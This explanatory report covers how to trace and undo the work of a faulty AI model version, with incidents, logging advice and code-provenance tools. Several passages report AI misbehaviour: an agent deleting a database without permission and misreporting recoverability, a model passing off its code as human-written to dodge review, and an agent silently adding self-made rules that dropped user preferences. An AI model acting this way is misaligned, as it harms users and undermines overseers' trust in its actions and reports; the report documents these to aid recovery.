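# Finding and undoing the work of a faulty AI model version: the code, documents and infrastructure that a rollback leaves in place

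## What returning to an earlier model leaves unchanged

A model rollback returns an AI system to an earlier version of its model, usually because the newer version turned out to be faulty. The switch can take minutes. For a chatbot that only answers questions, this fixes most of the problem because the bad answers stop. AI agents are harder to deal with because they also write code, change settings and send messages. Whatever a faulty agent wrote before the switch stays in place, and other people and programs may already rely on it.

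### Agents, versions and commits

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and one fixed set of weights is a model version. A supplier can put new weights behind the same product name, such as Claude or Gemini, so a firm that thinks it used one model all spring may have used several versions.

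*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for language-model systems that use tools and carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the tools the model calls and controls what text the model receives. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into six parts: the model, the prompts and policies, the persistent memory, the tools, the logic that orders the steps, and the constraints on what the agent may do. Because five of these parts are separate from the model, an agent can start to misbehave while its weights stay the same. What has to be withdrawn may then be a version of the harness, which the term "model rollback" also covers.

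Most software firms keep their code in a repository, a store of files under a version-control system such as Git. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes the altered lines, the time and an author's name. Merging a commit adds it to the shared copy from which the firm builds its product. Git also keeps earlier states of the files, so the firm can roll back its code, but it must do this separately because returning to an earlier model does not change the repository.

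### A control that human institutions lack

People who expect AI to be easier to control than human staff often point to the ability to return to an earlier model. An employer who discovers in May that an employee has been making bad decisions since March can retrain, supervise or dismiss the employee, but cannot return them to the way they were in February. An operator who kept the file of an earlier model version can load it and get exactly the same weights, and can do so for every running copy at once. Researchers rely on the same property when they restore a model to its original state after each experiment, so that one test does not affect the next.

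Even returning to an earlier model can be difficult in practice. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, warned that users may come to depend on a new model's capabilities, making it hard to restrict, and that customers and shareholders may oppose any restriction. A firm that rents its model can return only to versions the supplier still offers.

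Restoring an earlier model is easy, but undoing what the faulty version did is about as hard as undoing the same actions by a person. Human institutions cannot restore a person to an earlier state, but over a long time they have built ways to undo what people do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives two examples: banks can void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies can take down content. It adds that in many other domains somebody would still have to build the equivalent for agents, and that checking requests to undo actions could itself take a lot of human or AI labour.

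### Internal state and world state

Zhai and colleagues formalize this split by describing an agent at any time $t$ as a pair $(E_t, W_t)$. The epistemic state $E_t$ consists of the agent's context (the text currently available to the model) and the information it has accumulated. The world state $W_t$ consists of the changes that the agent's actions have made to its surroundings. An operator can always roll back the epistemic state by truncating the context. The world state is only partly recoverable, and how much can be recovered depends on the action, which Zhai and colleagues place in one of four classes of reversibility.

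If an agent sends an email at step 31 of a 40-step run and the operator then cuts the context back to step 25, the recipient still has the email, but the model no longer has any record of it.

Their paper deals with a user who changes her mind halfway through a task, while the same model carries on. A withdrawn model needs a third term. Write $M$ for the model version, $\pi_M$ for the way that version chooses its actions, and $o(W_t)$ for whatever part of the world the agent looks at. The next action is then

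$$a_{t+1} = \pi_M(E_t, o(W_t)).$$

Cutting the context replaces $E_t$ with an earlier $E_0$, and a model rollback replaces $M$ with an earlier $M_0$. Neither changes $W_t$, which includes the code, documents and infrastructure already in place. If the operator does both, the next action is $\pi_{M_0}(E_0, o(W_t))$. A sound model with a clean context therefore still works in an environment that the faulty version helped to build, and it takes that environment as given.

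The "always" in the claim about epistemic state is a little too strong for agents that keep a memory between sessions. That memory sits in files or a database, and ending the session does not clear it. An operator can restore an earlier version if somebody has prepared for this. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that appends every memory write to a log and saves snapshots of the whole memory. When asked in ordinary language to undo something, the system picks an earlier version. From then on the agent reads only what that version contained, even if it has seen more since.

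Rollback mechanisms for agents seem to be rare. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep state over time and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27. That count combines three operations: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. They judge that 27 is almost certainly too high for the last of these. Because the survey covers only a selection of works, the figure is a better guide to where researchers have put their effort than to how many agents in use can recover.

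Restoring only an agent's internal state can add to the damage. Ding and colleagues describe agents that, after returning to a saved checkpoint, repeat an earlier request in a slightly different form. The outside system treats the repeated request as new, so if it was a payment, the firm may pay twice.

*MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for agents that learn from their own memory, states that a rollback of digital state cannot automatically undo the effects of a tool call, a disclosure, a transaction or a human decision. For example, if a manager cancels a project because of an agent's report, deleting the report does not bring the project back. Lonkar accepts the same limit for rollback in his own scheme. The limit follows from what a rollback is, so neither author needed an experiment to establish it.

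In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, reported that the coding agent of the software company Replit had deleted a database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, checkpoints reversed the mistake. Switching to a different model would not have recovered any of the data. The agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, so its account of what could be undone was unreliable.

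### One week of an agent's work

An artifact is anything an agent has written that remains after its session ends. A hypothetical software firm runs an agent on a model version that it will withdraw on Saturday. In five working days, the agent leaves five kinds of artifact.

- On Monday it writes a function that rounds currency amounts; an engineer approves the function and the firm merges it. This is now ordinary code in the repository, and the firm's servers run it without calling any model.
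- On Tuesday it edits a deployment setting, raising the time that a server waits for the database from 5 seconds to 60 so that an error message goes away. The setting sits in a configuration file, and the deployment system applies that file at every release, whichever model the firm is using.
- On Wednesday it generates a runbook, a page of step-by-step instructions for staff who have to deal with an outage. The page is in the firm's internal wiki, where the engineer on night duty will follow it like any other page.
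- On Thursday it changes a prompt, the standing instructions that the firm's customer-support agent receives at the start of each conversation. The prompt is stored apart from the weights, so the older model version gets the new wording with its first customer after the rollback.
- On Friday it builds a new tool, a script that deletes old log files, and adds it to the list of tools that all the firm's agents can use. The list does not depend on the model version either, and the older version can call the script on Saturday afternoon.

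Returning to an earlier harness might restore the prompt and the tool list, but only if the firm versions them with the harness. This firm keeps them in a shared database, so they stay as the agent left them.

The five items also cause harm in different ways. The rounding function and the database setting affect the product directly, while the runbook causes harm when someone follows it. The prompt and the tool cause harm through other agents, including agents that run on a good model. Instruction files, the text files in a repository that agents read for guidance when a session starts, do the same.

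It is also quite possible that nothing on the list is wrong. A version that is faulty in one respect may still have rounded the currency correctly and written a decent runbook. By Saturday a colleague may have built the new invoices on top of Monday's function, and deleting it would then break invoices that nobody had reason to doubt. The rollback gives the firm good reason to distrust the version and check all five items, but not enough information to decide what to do with any of them.

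Some effects leave no artifact in the firm's own files. If the agent had also refunded a customer on Thursday, the money would be in the customer's account and the firm would have nothing to delete. Since August 2025, Rubrik has sold a "rewind" function that takes snapshots and can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Devvret Rishi, who works at Rubrik, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside the company using the agent are harder to undo.

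### How much code models now write

When agents wrote only a few scripts, an engineer could go through them in an afternoon, but agents now write far more code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May, up from the low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

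Similarly, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in April in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generates 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. The figure for 2024 was 25%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

Both figures come from companies that sell the tools in question, so they call for some caution, and they may not measure the same thing. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It admits that its attribution pipeline has gaps, so it regards the figure as conservative; its leaders have put the share at 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included. Pichai does not explain what counts as AI-generated. Neither figure is broken down by model version, which somebody cleaning up after a faulty version would need. Few firms can have better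 means than Anthropic of telling which code their models wrote, so similar gaps are probably common.

AI writes a smaller share of code outside the companies that build the models. A study in the journal *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub in the United States, and less elsewhere. Use has grown since the study came out in January. Anthropic reports, in an analysis of how people use Claude Code, that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. GitHub received roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and, according to figures Anthropic cites, 275 million a week by mid-2026.

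### The invented firm in numbers

The firm in the week-long example above uses more than one agent. Over 47 days it merges 10,000 changes, each a single commit. People wrote 2,000 of them and agents wrote 8,000. Of the agents' changes, 2,400 came from the model version the firm later finds faulty, and 5,600 came from other versions. These numbers are all invented, but the agents' 80% share is close to what Anthropic reports for itself, although Anthropic counts lines rather than changes.

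| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 20% |
| Agents on other model versions | 5,600 | 56% |
| Agents on the faulty version | 2,400 | 24% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% |

The faulty version accounts for an average of 51 merged changes a day and three in ten of all changes the agents merged. These figures exclude the wiki pages, the prompts in the database and the refunds, which don't pass through the repository.

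Restoring the whole repository to its state at the start of the period would remove the 2,400 changes, but it would also remove the other 7,600, which are seven weeks of work that the firm has no particular reason to doubt. Restoring a snapshot works much better for a database that an agent deleted an hour ago than for a fault discovered after weeks of normal business.

So the firm has to pick out the 2,400 changes, but on the day of the rollback it doesn't have all the information in the table. If it can tell agents' commits from people's but not one model version's from another's, the suspect set (everything the faulty version may have produced or altered) contains all 8,000 agent changes. If the agents committed under the names of the engineers who started them, the set contains all 10,000 changes.

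## Establishing which version was faulty, when it ran and how it failed

The firm's first task is to establish which version was faulty, when it was in use, and which requests it answered badly. A request is one call to a model, and an agent may make hundreds of them in a session. Users' complaints seldom supply these facts. The cases below all come from Anthropic, which has published detailed accounts of its own faults. They show that even the provider can take weeks to work out what went wrong.

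### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers' own programs that called the models through Anthropic's API.

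On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results much faster. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default, and Anthropic restored high as the default on 7 April.

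Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic intended the change of 26 March to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, after one idle hour the harness deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started.

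On 16 April Anthropic added limits to Claude Code's system prompt of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, the limits made the code Claude Code wrote worse. Anthropic removed them on 20 April, after one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

| Change to the harness | Start | End | Length | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
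| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Loss of reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The episode lasted 47 days, but from 10 to 16 April none of the three faults was active. A customer who knows only the episode's start and end dates would distrust six days of work for no reason. The faults' end dates are also approximate. The idle-session bug was in the program on the user's machine, and version 2.1.101 fixed it, so a session left open since 9 April may well have kept the bug after 10 April.

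Anthropic does not say what share of users each of the three changes affected. The idle-session bug could have affected a large share of heavy users. The software developer Willison (2026) had 11 idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones.

The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that were resumed after sitting idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so engineers took over a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code, the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the length limits. Engineers found the drop in performance only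 when they ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. Some staff were also using a different build from the one customers had. Because each fault reached different users at different times, the early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback.

Customers learned most of this late. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. The account of 23 April gave dates, models and the program versions with the fixes, but no advice about the code that customers had accepted over those seven weeks. Anthropic also reset its subscribers' usage limits, which let them use the tool more but didn't help anyone check what it had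 already written.

It is hard to say how much checking that code needed. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which measures something different and covers only the length limits. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. Two older Claude models did so in 51% and 50% of tasks, so Veracode's results are hardly evidence of a decline. Opus 4.7 was also not released until 16 April.

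### Three server bugs in 2025

A fault can also be in the servers that run the model, even when the weights and the harness are fine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs from August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context, and the answers got worse. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. The problem was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, with the share peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

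A small share of requests can touch a much larger share of the finished work. If a share $q$ of requests is faulty and a commit takes $n$ requests, the chance that at least one faulty answer went into the commit is

$$1-(1-q)^n,$$

provided that the faults strike independently. With $q = 0.008$ and 50 requests per commit, the chance is about 33%. In this case the faults were not independent, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. The real share of commits was therefore probably lower than the formula gives, but those commits would have contained more bad answers each.

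On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured another set of servers. The models on them occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

A deployment on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) also triggered a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next word. The bug certainly affected Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic thinks it may also have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, one of its most popular models, so it does not know whether the fault occurred there, but it undid the change on that model as a precaution. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this bug or the stray characters affected. Its privacy controls made the investigation harder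 because they limit when its engineers can look at customers' conversations.

The 2025 case also shows why complaints are a bad way to date a fault. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, 24 days after the routing error began, so a firm that dated the fault from the spike would have missed the suspect work done before it. The end date depended on the supplier. Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September, but the rollout on Bedrock did not finish until 18 September.

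### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that deliberately weakened its answers to people using it to develop frontier AI models, for example by building training pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a safety document published with the model, that users would not be able to see these safeguards at work. According to the original passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, Fable 5 would answer such requests less effectively instead of handing them to another model.

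Anthropic named three methods: changing the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights. Fine-tuning makes "the served version" ambiguous, because an answer produced with modified weights strictly comes from a different model version, even though the customer sees the same name.

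Anthropic estimates that the safeguards affected about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Nearly all customers could therefore ignore them. But if the affected organizations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly three in ten of their requests would have triggered the safeguards (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would make that share lower.

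In response to protests from AI researchers, Anthropic apologized on 10 June and promised to make the safeguards visible, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Edwin Arbus of Anthropic said the hidden safeguards ran for the first two days after launch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026). Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US export-control order and restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By the company's account, the suspect period is therefore a few days in June.

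During those days, a customer could not tell whether the safeguards had affected a particular answer. The answer was labelled Fable 5, the code might run and pass its tests, and any model sometimes gives a mediocre answer without interference. Only Anthropic could know which requests had triggered the safeguards, and its published figures are totals.

### Why a customer may not know which version answered

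Providers usually offer an exact identifier for each model version, but a firm that requests a model by its general name gets whichever version the provider currently assigns to that name.

Automatic fallback has a similar effect within a single session. After Anthropic revised the safeguards, Fable 5's classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) began to block requests on frontier AI development openly, as they already did for some requests on cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), what happens after a block depends on the product. In the apps, the most recent Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. The API refuses by default and states a category, but developers can opt in to automatic fallback, in which case the response identifies the substitution. Some other interfaces always fall back and emit a session event.

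The information therefore exists, but a program that saves only the text of the answer discards it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 broadly, rerouting risky requests to Opus 4.8* cites Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, so another model did some of the work in fewer than one session in twenty. Anthropic acknowledges that its newer cybersecurity classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often, so the share may have risen for coding since July.

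Some firms also switch models themselves. They run a gateway, a program between their agents and the model providers that moves requests to another model when one fails. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes an incident on 25 October 2026 that affected five Claude models for half an hour. During such an outage, an agent set to use Opus might finish its task on another company's model. The gateway would count a valid but poor answer as a success.

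In a staged rollout, the provider gives a new version to a small group of users before everyone else. Anthropic already did this in 2025, and after the Claude Code faults it promised more gradual rollouts. Staged rollouts catch some faults early, but until the rollout finishes, two engineers in the same office may be using different versions.

A single commit may also contain work by several models, because agents can hand parts of a task to sub-agents that run on a different, often cheaper, model. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports data from Vercel, which sells a gateway, showing that many of its customers use several models and that a model has a "half-life" of about six weeks. If other firms are similar, many will change their main model within any 47-day period, and a commit's date will not show which version wrote it.

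### What to log

The harness or the gateway should write the log, because a model's statements about its own work are not dependable. Among the shortcomings that Anthropic lists for the model behind Fable 5 is a case in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. For each request, the log needs:

- the time, the model name that the agent asked for and the exact identifier in the response
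- any refusal category, fallback notice or session event
- the provider's request identifier and the platform that answered, such as Anthropic's own API or Bedrock
- the harness version, the effort setting and a fingerprint of the system prompt
- the session identifier and, for a sub-agent, the identifier of the session that started it.

Knowing only which version was served would have helped customers little in the cases above. The table lists what they would have needed instead.

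| Fault | Model name in the log | What would identify the affected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 | As usual | Effort setting |
| Idle-session bug, 2026 | As usual | Harness version and gaps of over an hour |
| Length limits, 2026 | As usual | Harness version or prompt fingerprint |
| Routing error, 2025 | As usual | Request identifier, if the provider looks it up |
| Stray characters, 2025 | As usual | The text of the output |
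| Hidden limits in Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Request identifier, if the provider looks it up |
| Visible fallback from Fable 5 | An Opus model | The model name itself |

Anthropic asks for identifiers when it investigates a complaint. In November 2026, a developer known as Astropulse claimed that Claude had spoiled his image model, and Arbus asked him for his session IDs, Freedom Bunker reports.

Firms also have to keep their logs for long enough. Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code faults 50 days after the first of them began. A firm that deleted its logs after 30 days would by then have lost the logs from the first 20 days of the period it needed to examine.

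### Three kinds of fault

Once the firm knows which version was faulty and when it ran, the work it has to examine depends on how the version failed. The version may have produced generally worse work, repeated one error, or deliberately caused harm and hidden it.

A fault that lowers quality generally, as the reduced reasoning effort did, produces more of the ordinary mistakes that any version makes. There is no pattern to search for, so every artifact from the period is slightly suspect. If 5% of changes normally contain a defect and the fault raises this to 8%, 1,000 changes will contain about 80 defects. About 50 of those would have been there anyway, and nothing distinguishes the other 30. Just to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need to check more than 1,000 changes from the bad period and as many from a good one. It makes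 more sense to start with the changes that could do the most damage.

A repeated error is much easier to deal with because the firm can search for it. The stray Thai characters of 2025 are an extreme example. One search of the repository would find them, whoever committed the file. The search should cover more than the faulty version's own work, since people and other agents may have copied the mistake. But it will find only errors that somebody can describe. A server fault that inserts a Thai word could presumably also insert a wrong digit, which a search would miss because it looks like any other digit.

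Deliberate harm requires the widest examination. Sampling works badly because even a few harmful changes can do the damage, and the model may have put them where reviewers seldom look. If 3 changes out of 2,400 are harmful, a random check of 240 has about a 73% chance of missing all of them. Tests and summaries written by the same version are also poor evidence, as are its approvals of other agents' code. The period under examination starts on the version's first day in use, since it may have hidden harm long before anyone noticed. The limits in Fable 5 call for some of the same suspicion, but only for work on AI development from those few days in June. In that case, Anthropic concealed the limits, not the model.

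A firm may struggle to tell which kind of fault it has. In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of silently adding rules that ignored members' stated skin-tone preferences. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that the company drew its timeline from session logs, Slack messages and the history of code changes, and that the commit lists Opus 5.5 as co-author. Freedom Bunker relays Kozloski's account that several agents contributed to that commit. He says one set ethnicity aside as a "protected trait", another added skin tone, and a third deleted the preferences while fixing the code. About a month later, by his account, a different agent applied the same rule to a new task.

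People disagree about whether anyone hid this. One of the people Kozloski invited to check the logs pointed out that Claude had told the engineer about the dropped preferences, and that the summary sent for review mentioned them in one line. Kozloski had also begun his audit with a leading question, by asking Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Arbus denied that Anthropic trains Claude to sabotage work and blamed "overcaution", the model's tendency to stick to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. If Anthropic is right, Keeper has a repeated error and can search for self-made rules, but if Kozloski is right, Keeper has to distrust everything that version wrote, including its reports to managers.

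### The invented firm with and without logs

The invented firm's supplier announces that one model version had faulty weights throughout the 47 days. The firm's agents commit under their own names, so if it knows only the dates, it has to treat the 8,000 agent changes as suspect.

Logs of the served version cut them to 2,400, a reduction of 70% before anyone has read a line of code.

This works because the fault lay in one version's weights. If it had been in a harness that all the firm's agents shared, as with Claude Code, the firm could not have used model identifiers to rule out any of the 8,000 changes, and would have had to narrow them down by harness version and settings. If the error repeated in a known pattern, the firm could search all 10,000 for it.

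The logs record requests, but the firm has to examine commits. It can link the two only if it also stored the session identifier with each commit.

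## Recording which model version made each change

A Git commit has no field for a model version, so firms and open-source projects add provenance records, which identify the agent, model version and session that produced an artifact. The simplest is one line of text in the commit message, and more detailed ones give this information for individual lines of code.

| Record | Question it answers |
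|---|---|
| Label in the commit message | Did an AI tool help with this commit, and which one? |
| Line-level attribution | Which session and model wrote this line? |
| Session transcript | What instructions did the agent have, and what else did it do? |
| Build attestation | Which released programs contain this commit? |

### Labels in the commit message

A commit message can end with trailers, lines that consist of a name, a colon and a value. Three trailers now in use for AI work look like this:

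```
Co-authored-by: Copilot
Generated-by: Claude-3.5-Sonnet
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Developers used the Co-authored-by line in commit messages to credit a second person long before coding tools began adding their own names. The detail in the line varies by tool. The commit at the centre of the Keeper dispute listed Opus 5.5, whereas Copilot's line gives only the product name, and Copilot can run models from several companies.

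The second trailer comes from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects. Its *Commit messages for AI-assisted code* advises contributors to name the actual tool instead of a generic label, to help trace the code's origin later. But its examples include products such as Cursor as well as models, and even Claude-3.5-Sonnet is ambiguous because Anthropic released two versions under that name in 2024. The guidance is an unofficial draft, and projects can adopt or change the convention as they like.

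The Linux kernel project used to ask contributors for more. Its policy grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting and shipped with Linux 7.0 (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). In the original wording of *AI Coding Assistants*, the project asked for the agent's name and the model version, followed by any specialized analysis tools, such as coccinelle and sparse. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for this. Developers could find the commits a model had helped to write if a copyright ruling went against it, or if it turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. He could not guess whether either use would prove worthwhile.

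In July 2026 Brauner (2026), a kernel developer, proposed removing the model version. In his view it advertised proprietary software for free and added little or no useful information. The Linux kernel documentation for upcoming releases now asks for this instead:

```
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

A reviewer can still see that a patch needs extra care, but someone who later has to find one faulty model's work will get every commit that any model helped with.

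### How Git AI records each line

A single label per commit is often too coarse, because one commit can contain work from several sessions and from a person. Git AI, an open-source Git extension that is now part of OpenAI, records authorship line by line. It works in four steps.

1. The harness notifies Git AI before and after each tool call. When the agent has edited a file or run a shell command, Git AI compares the files with their last recorded state and marks the difference as AI-written.
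2. If a person edits the files between agent runs, Git AI stores that difference separately as human-written. These intermediate records, or checkpoints, stay on the developer's machine for the time being.
3. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into one record and attaches it to the commit as a Git note. A note is text that Git stores alongside a commit, so it leaves the commit and its message unchanged.
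4. For each file, the note lists the sessions and the lines they wrote. It also gives each session's agent, model and human author, with a link to the conversation.

In the format that Git AI documents, the first part of a note on two files could look like this:

```
billing/rounding.py
  session_a 1-8,10-21
  session_b 9,22-30
billing/invoice.py
  session_a 12-19
```

The first session wrote 28 of the 38 lines and the second wrote the other 10, including one in the middle of the first session's work. If only the second session ran on the faulty version, a reviewer can start with those 10 lines. The reviewer should probably also read the surrounding lines, since a change to line 9 can alter what lines 10 to 21 do.

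### Keeping the record when the history changes

Git identifies a commit by its hash, which is computed from the commit's contents and its place in the history. Developers often tidy their commits before merging them, which creates new commits with new hashes. The notes would normally stay with the old commits, so Git AI detects these operations and rewrites the notes to match the new ones, usually within 5 to 100 milliseconds.

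A rebase reapplies a developer's commits on top of a newer copy of the shared code. Each old commit has one new counterpart, so Git AI can copy the note to it. If the files now differ, Git AI replays the commits and rebuilds the record. In the example above, suppose a colleague has added five lines at the top of `rounding.py`. The second session's lines move from 9 and 22–30 to 14 and 27–35, and Git AI would credit line 14 to the wrong session if it copied the note without correcting it.

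A squash merge combines several commits into one. If version A wrote a function over three commits and version B corrected two of its lines in a fourth, Git AI merges the four records and still attributes those two lines to B. If the versions are instead labelled in commit messages, the combined message may name both, provided that whoever merges the code doesn't trim it, but it cannot show which version wrote which line.

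A cherry-pick copies one commit to another branch, for instance to add a fix to an older release that some customers still use. Git AI looks up which of the copied lines an AI wrote and attaches that information to the new commit. Without that information, a firm that searched for a faulty commit by its hash would miss the copy in the older release.

The open-source tool agentdiff gives every record its own ID and treats the commit hash as supplementary, so the record survives if the commit is replaced. Somebody still has to match the record to lines in the new commit.

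Morrison's *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* proposes signing the hash of a commit's tree (its complete set of files) and states that this preserves attribution through rebase, cherry-pick and squash. That looks too optimistic, because the tree hash stays the same only when the resulting files are identical. If a rebase brings in a colleague's change to any file, the hash changes.

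### Finding every line that one version wrote

With labels that include the version, one command lists the commits:

```
git log --all --grep="version-x"
```

Many of those commits may contain lines that somebody has since replaced. To find what is still in the code, the investigator can combine the notes with `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. Git AI has its own blame command that adds the AI author to each line, and a short script can do the same and filter by model:

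```
git fetch origin refs/notes/ai:refs/notes/ai

for each file F in the current code:
    for each line L in F:
        C, P, N = commit, path and line number,
                  from: git blame --line-porcelain F
        S = session that wrote line N of P,
            from: git notes --ref=ai show C
        if the model of S is "version-x":
            print F, L, C, S
```

The first line fetches the notes, because an ordinary copy of a repository leaves them out. The script looks up the path and line number as they were in commit C, because the file may have moved or grown since then. The firm should run the script on every supported branch, and "version-x" has to be the exact identifier from the request logs.

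This script misses deletions. If the faulty version removed a check that stopped customers from seeing one another's invoices, `git blame` has no line to report. The search of commit messages would still find the commit, so both are worth running.

Blame also credits each line to whoever changed it last, so after an automatic formatter reindents a file, the whole file appears to be the formatter's work. Git can ignore changes in spacing and skip a list of commits that the firm knows only changed formatting.

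### Agent Trace and stored sessions

A firm that uses several coding tools needs their records in one format. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, proposed such a format in *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1.0. According to Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), the format's supporters include Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google's Jules and Cognition itself, which sells coding agents.

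The sample record in *Agent Trace* contains:

- the commit and the time
- the tool, Cursor, and its version, 2.4.0
- the model, `anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101`
- the file and the lines, 42 to 67, with a hash of their content
- a link to the conversation.

The date in the model's identifier distinguishes it from other weights with the same product name. Customers would have needed the tool version, which identifies the harness, to trace the idle-session bug in Claude Code. The hash can help to find lines that somebody has moved without editing. A record can also name a different contributor for one range of lines, which is useful when one agent hands a task to another.

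In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks gave the Agent Trace format its cautious rating of "Assess". Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that the specification leaves open how to store the records. Two tools can therefore follow it and still keep their records in different places.

A session transcript contains the user's instructions, the model's replies, and every tool call with its result. con/serve's *Git AI* compares line-level attribution with git-memento and Entire.io, which keep the context of whole sessions, and suggests that a team could use both approaches. The transcript is especially useful for undoing a faulty version's actions that never reached the repository, such as a command that changed a database.

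Transcripts can also contain passwords and personal data, so Git AI stores them outside Git. Developers working alone keep transcripts on their own machines, while teams can use a shared store that has access controls and removes secrets automatically. A firm that relies on copies on laptops will lose some whenever an engineer leaves and the IT department wipes their laptop.

### Signed records of what went into a release

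Customers run finished programs, so the firm also has to know which releases contain a suspect commit. The in-toto framework defines attestations, which are signed statements about a file identified by its hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies a build attestation that records the build system, the source and the other inputs. If the attestation lists the source as commit R, the firm can check in Git whether the suspect commit is an ancestor of R. If it is, the release contains the suspect change, unless somebody reverted it first.

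A build attestation of this kind does not record who or what wrote the source code. The in-toto format lets a firm define other types of statement, so the firm could also sign a record of the model version. For each commit, agentdiff already signs a record of the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the line ranges.

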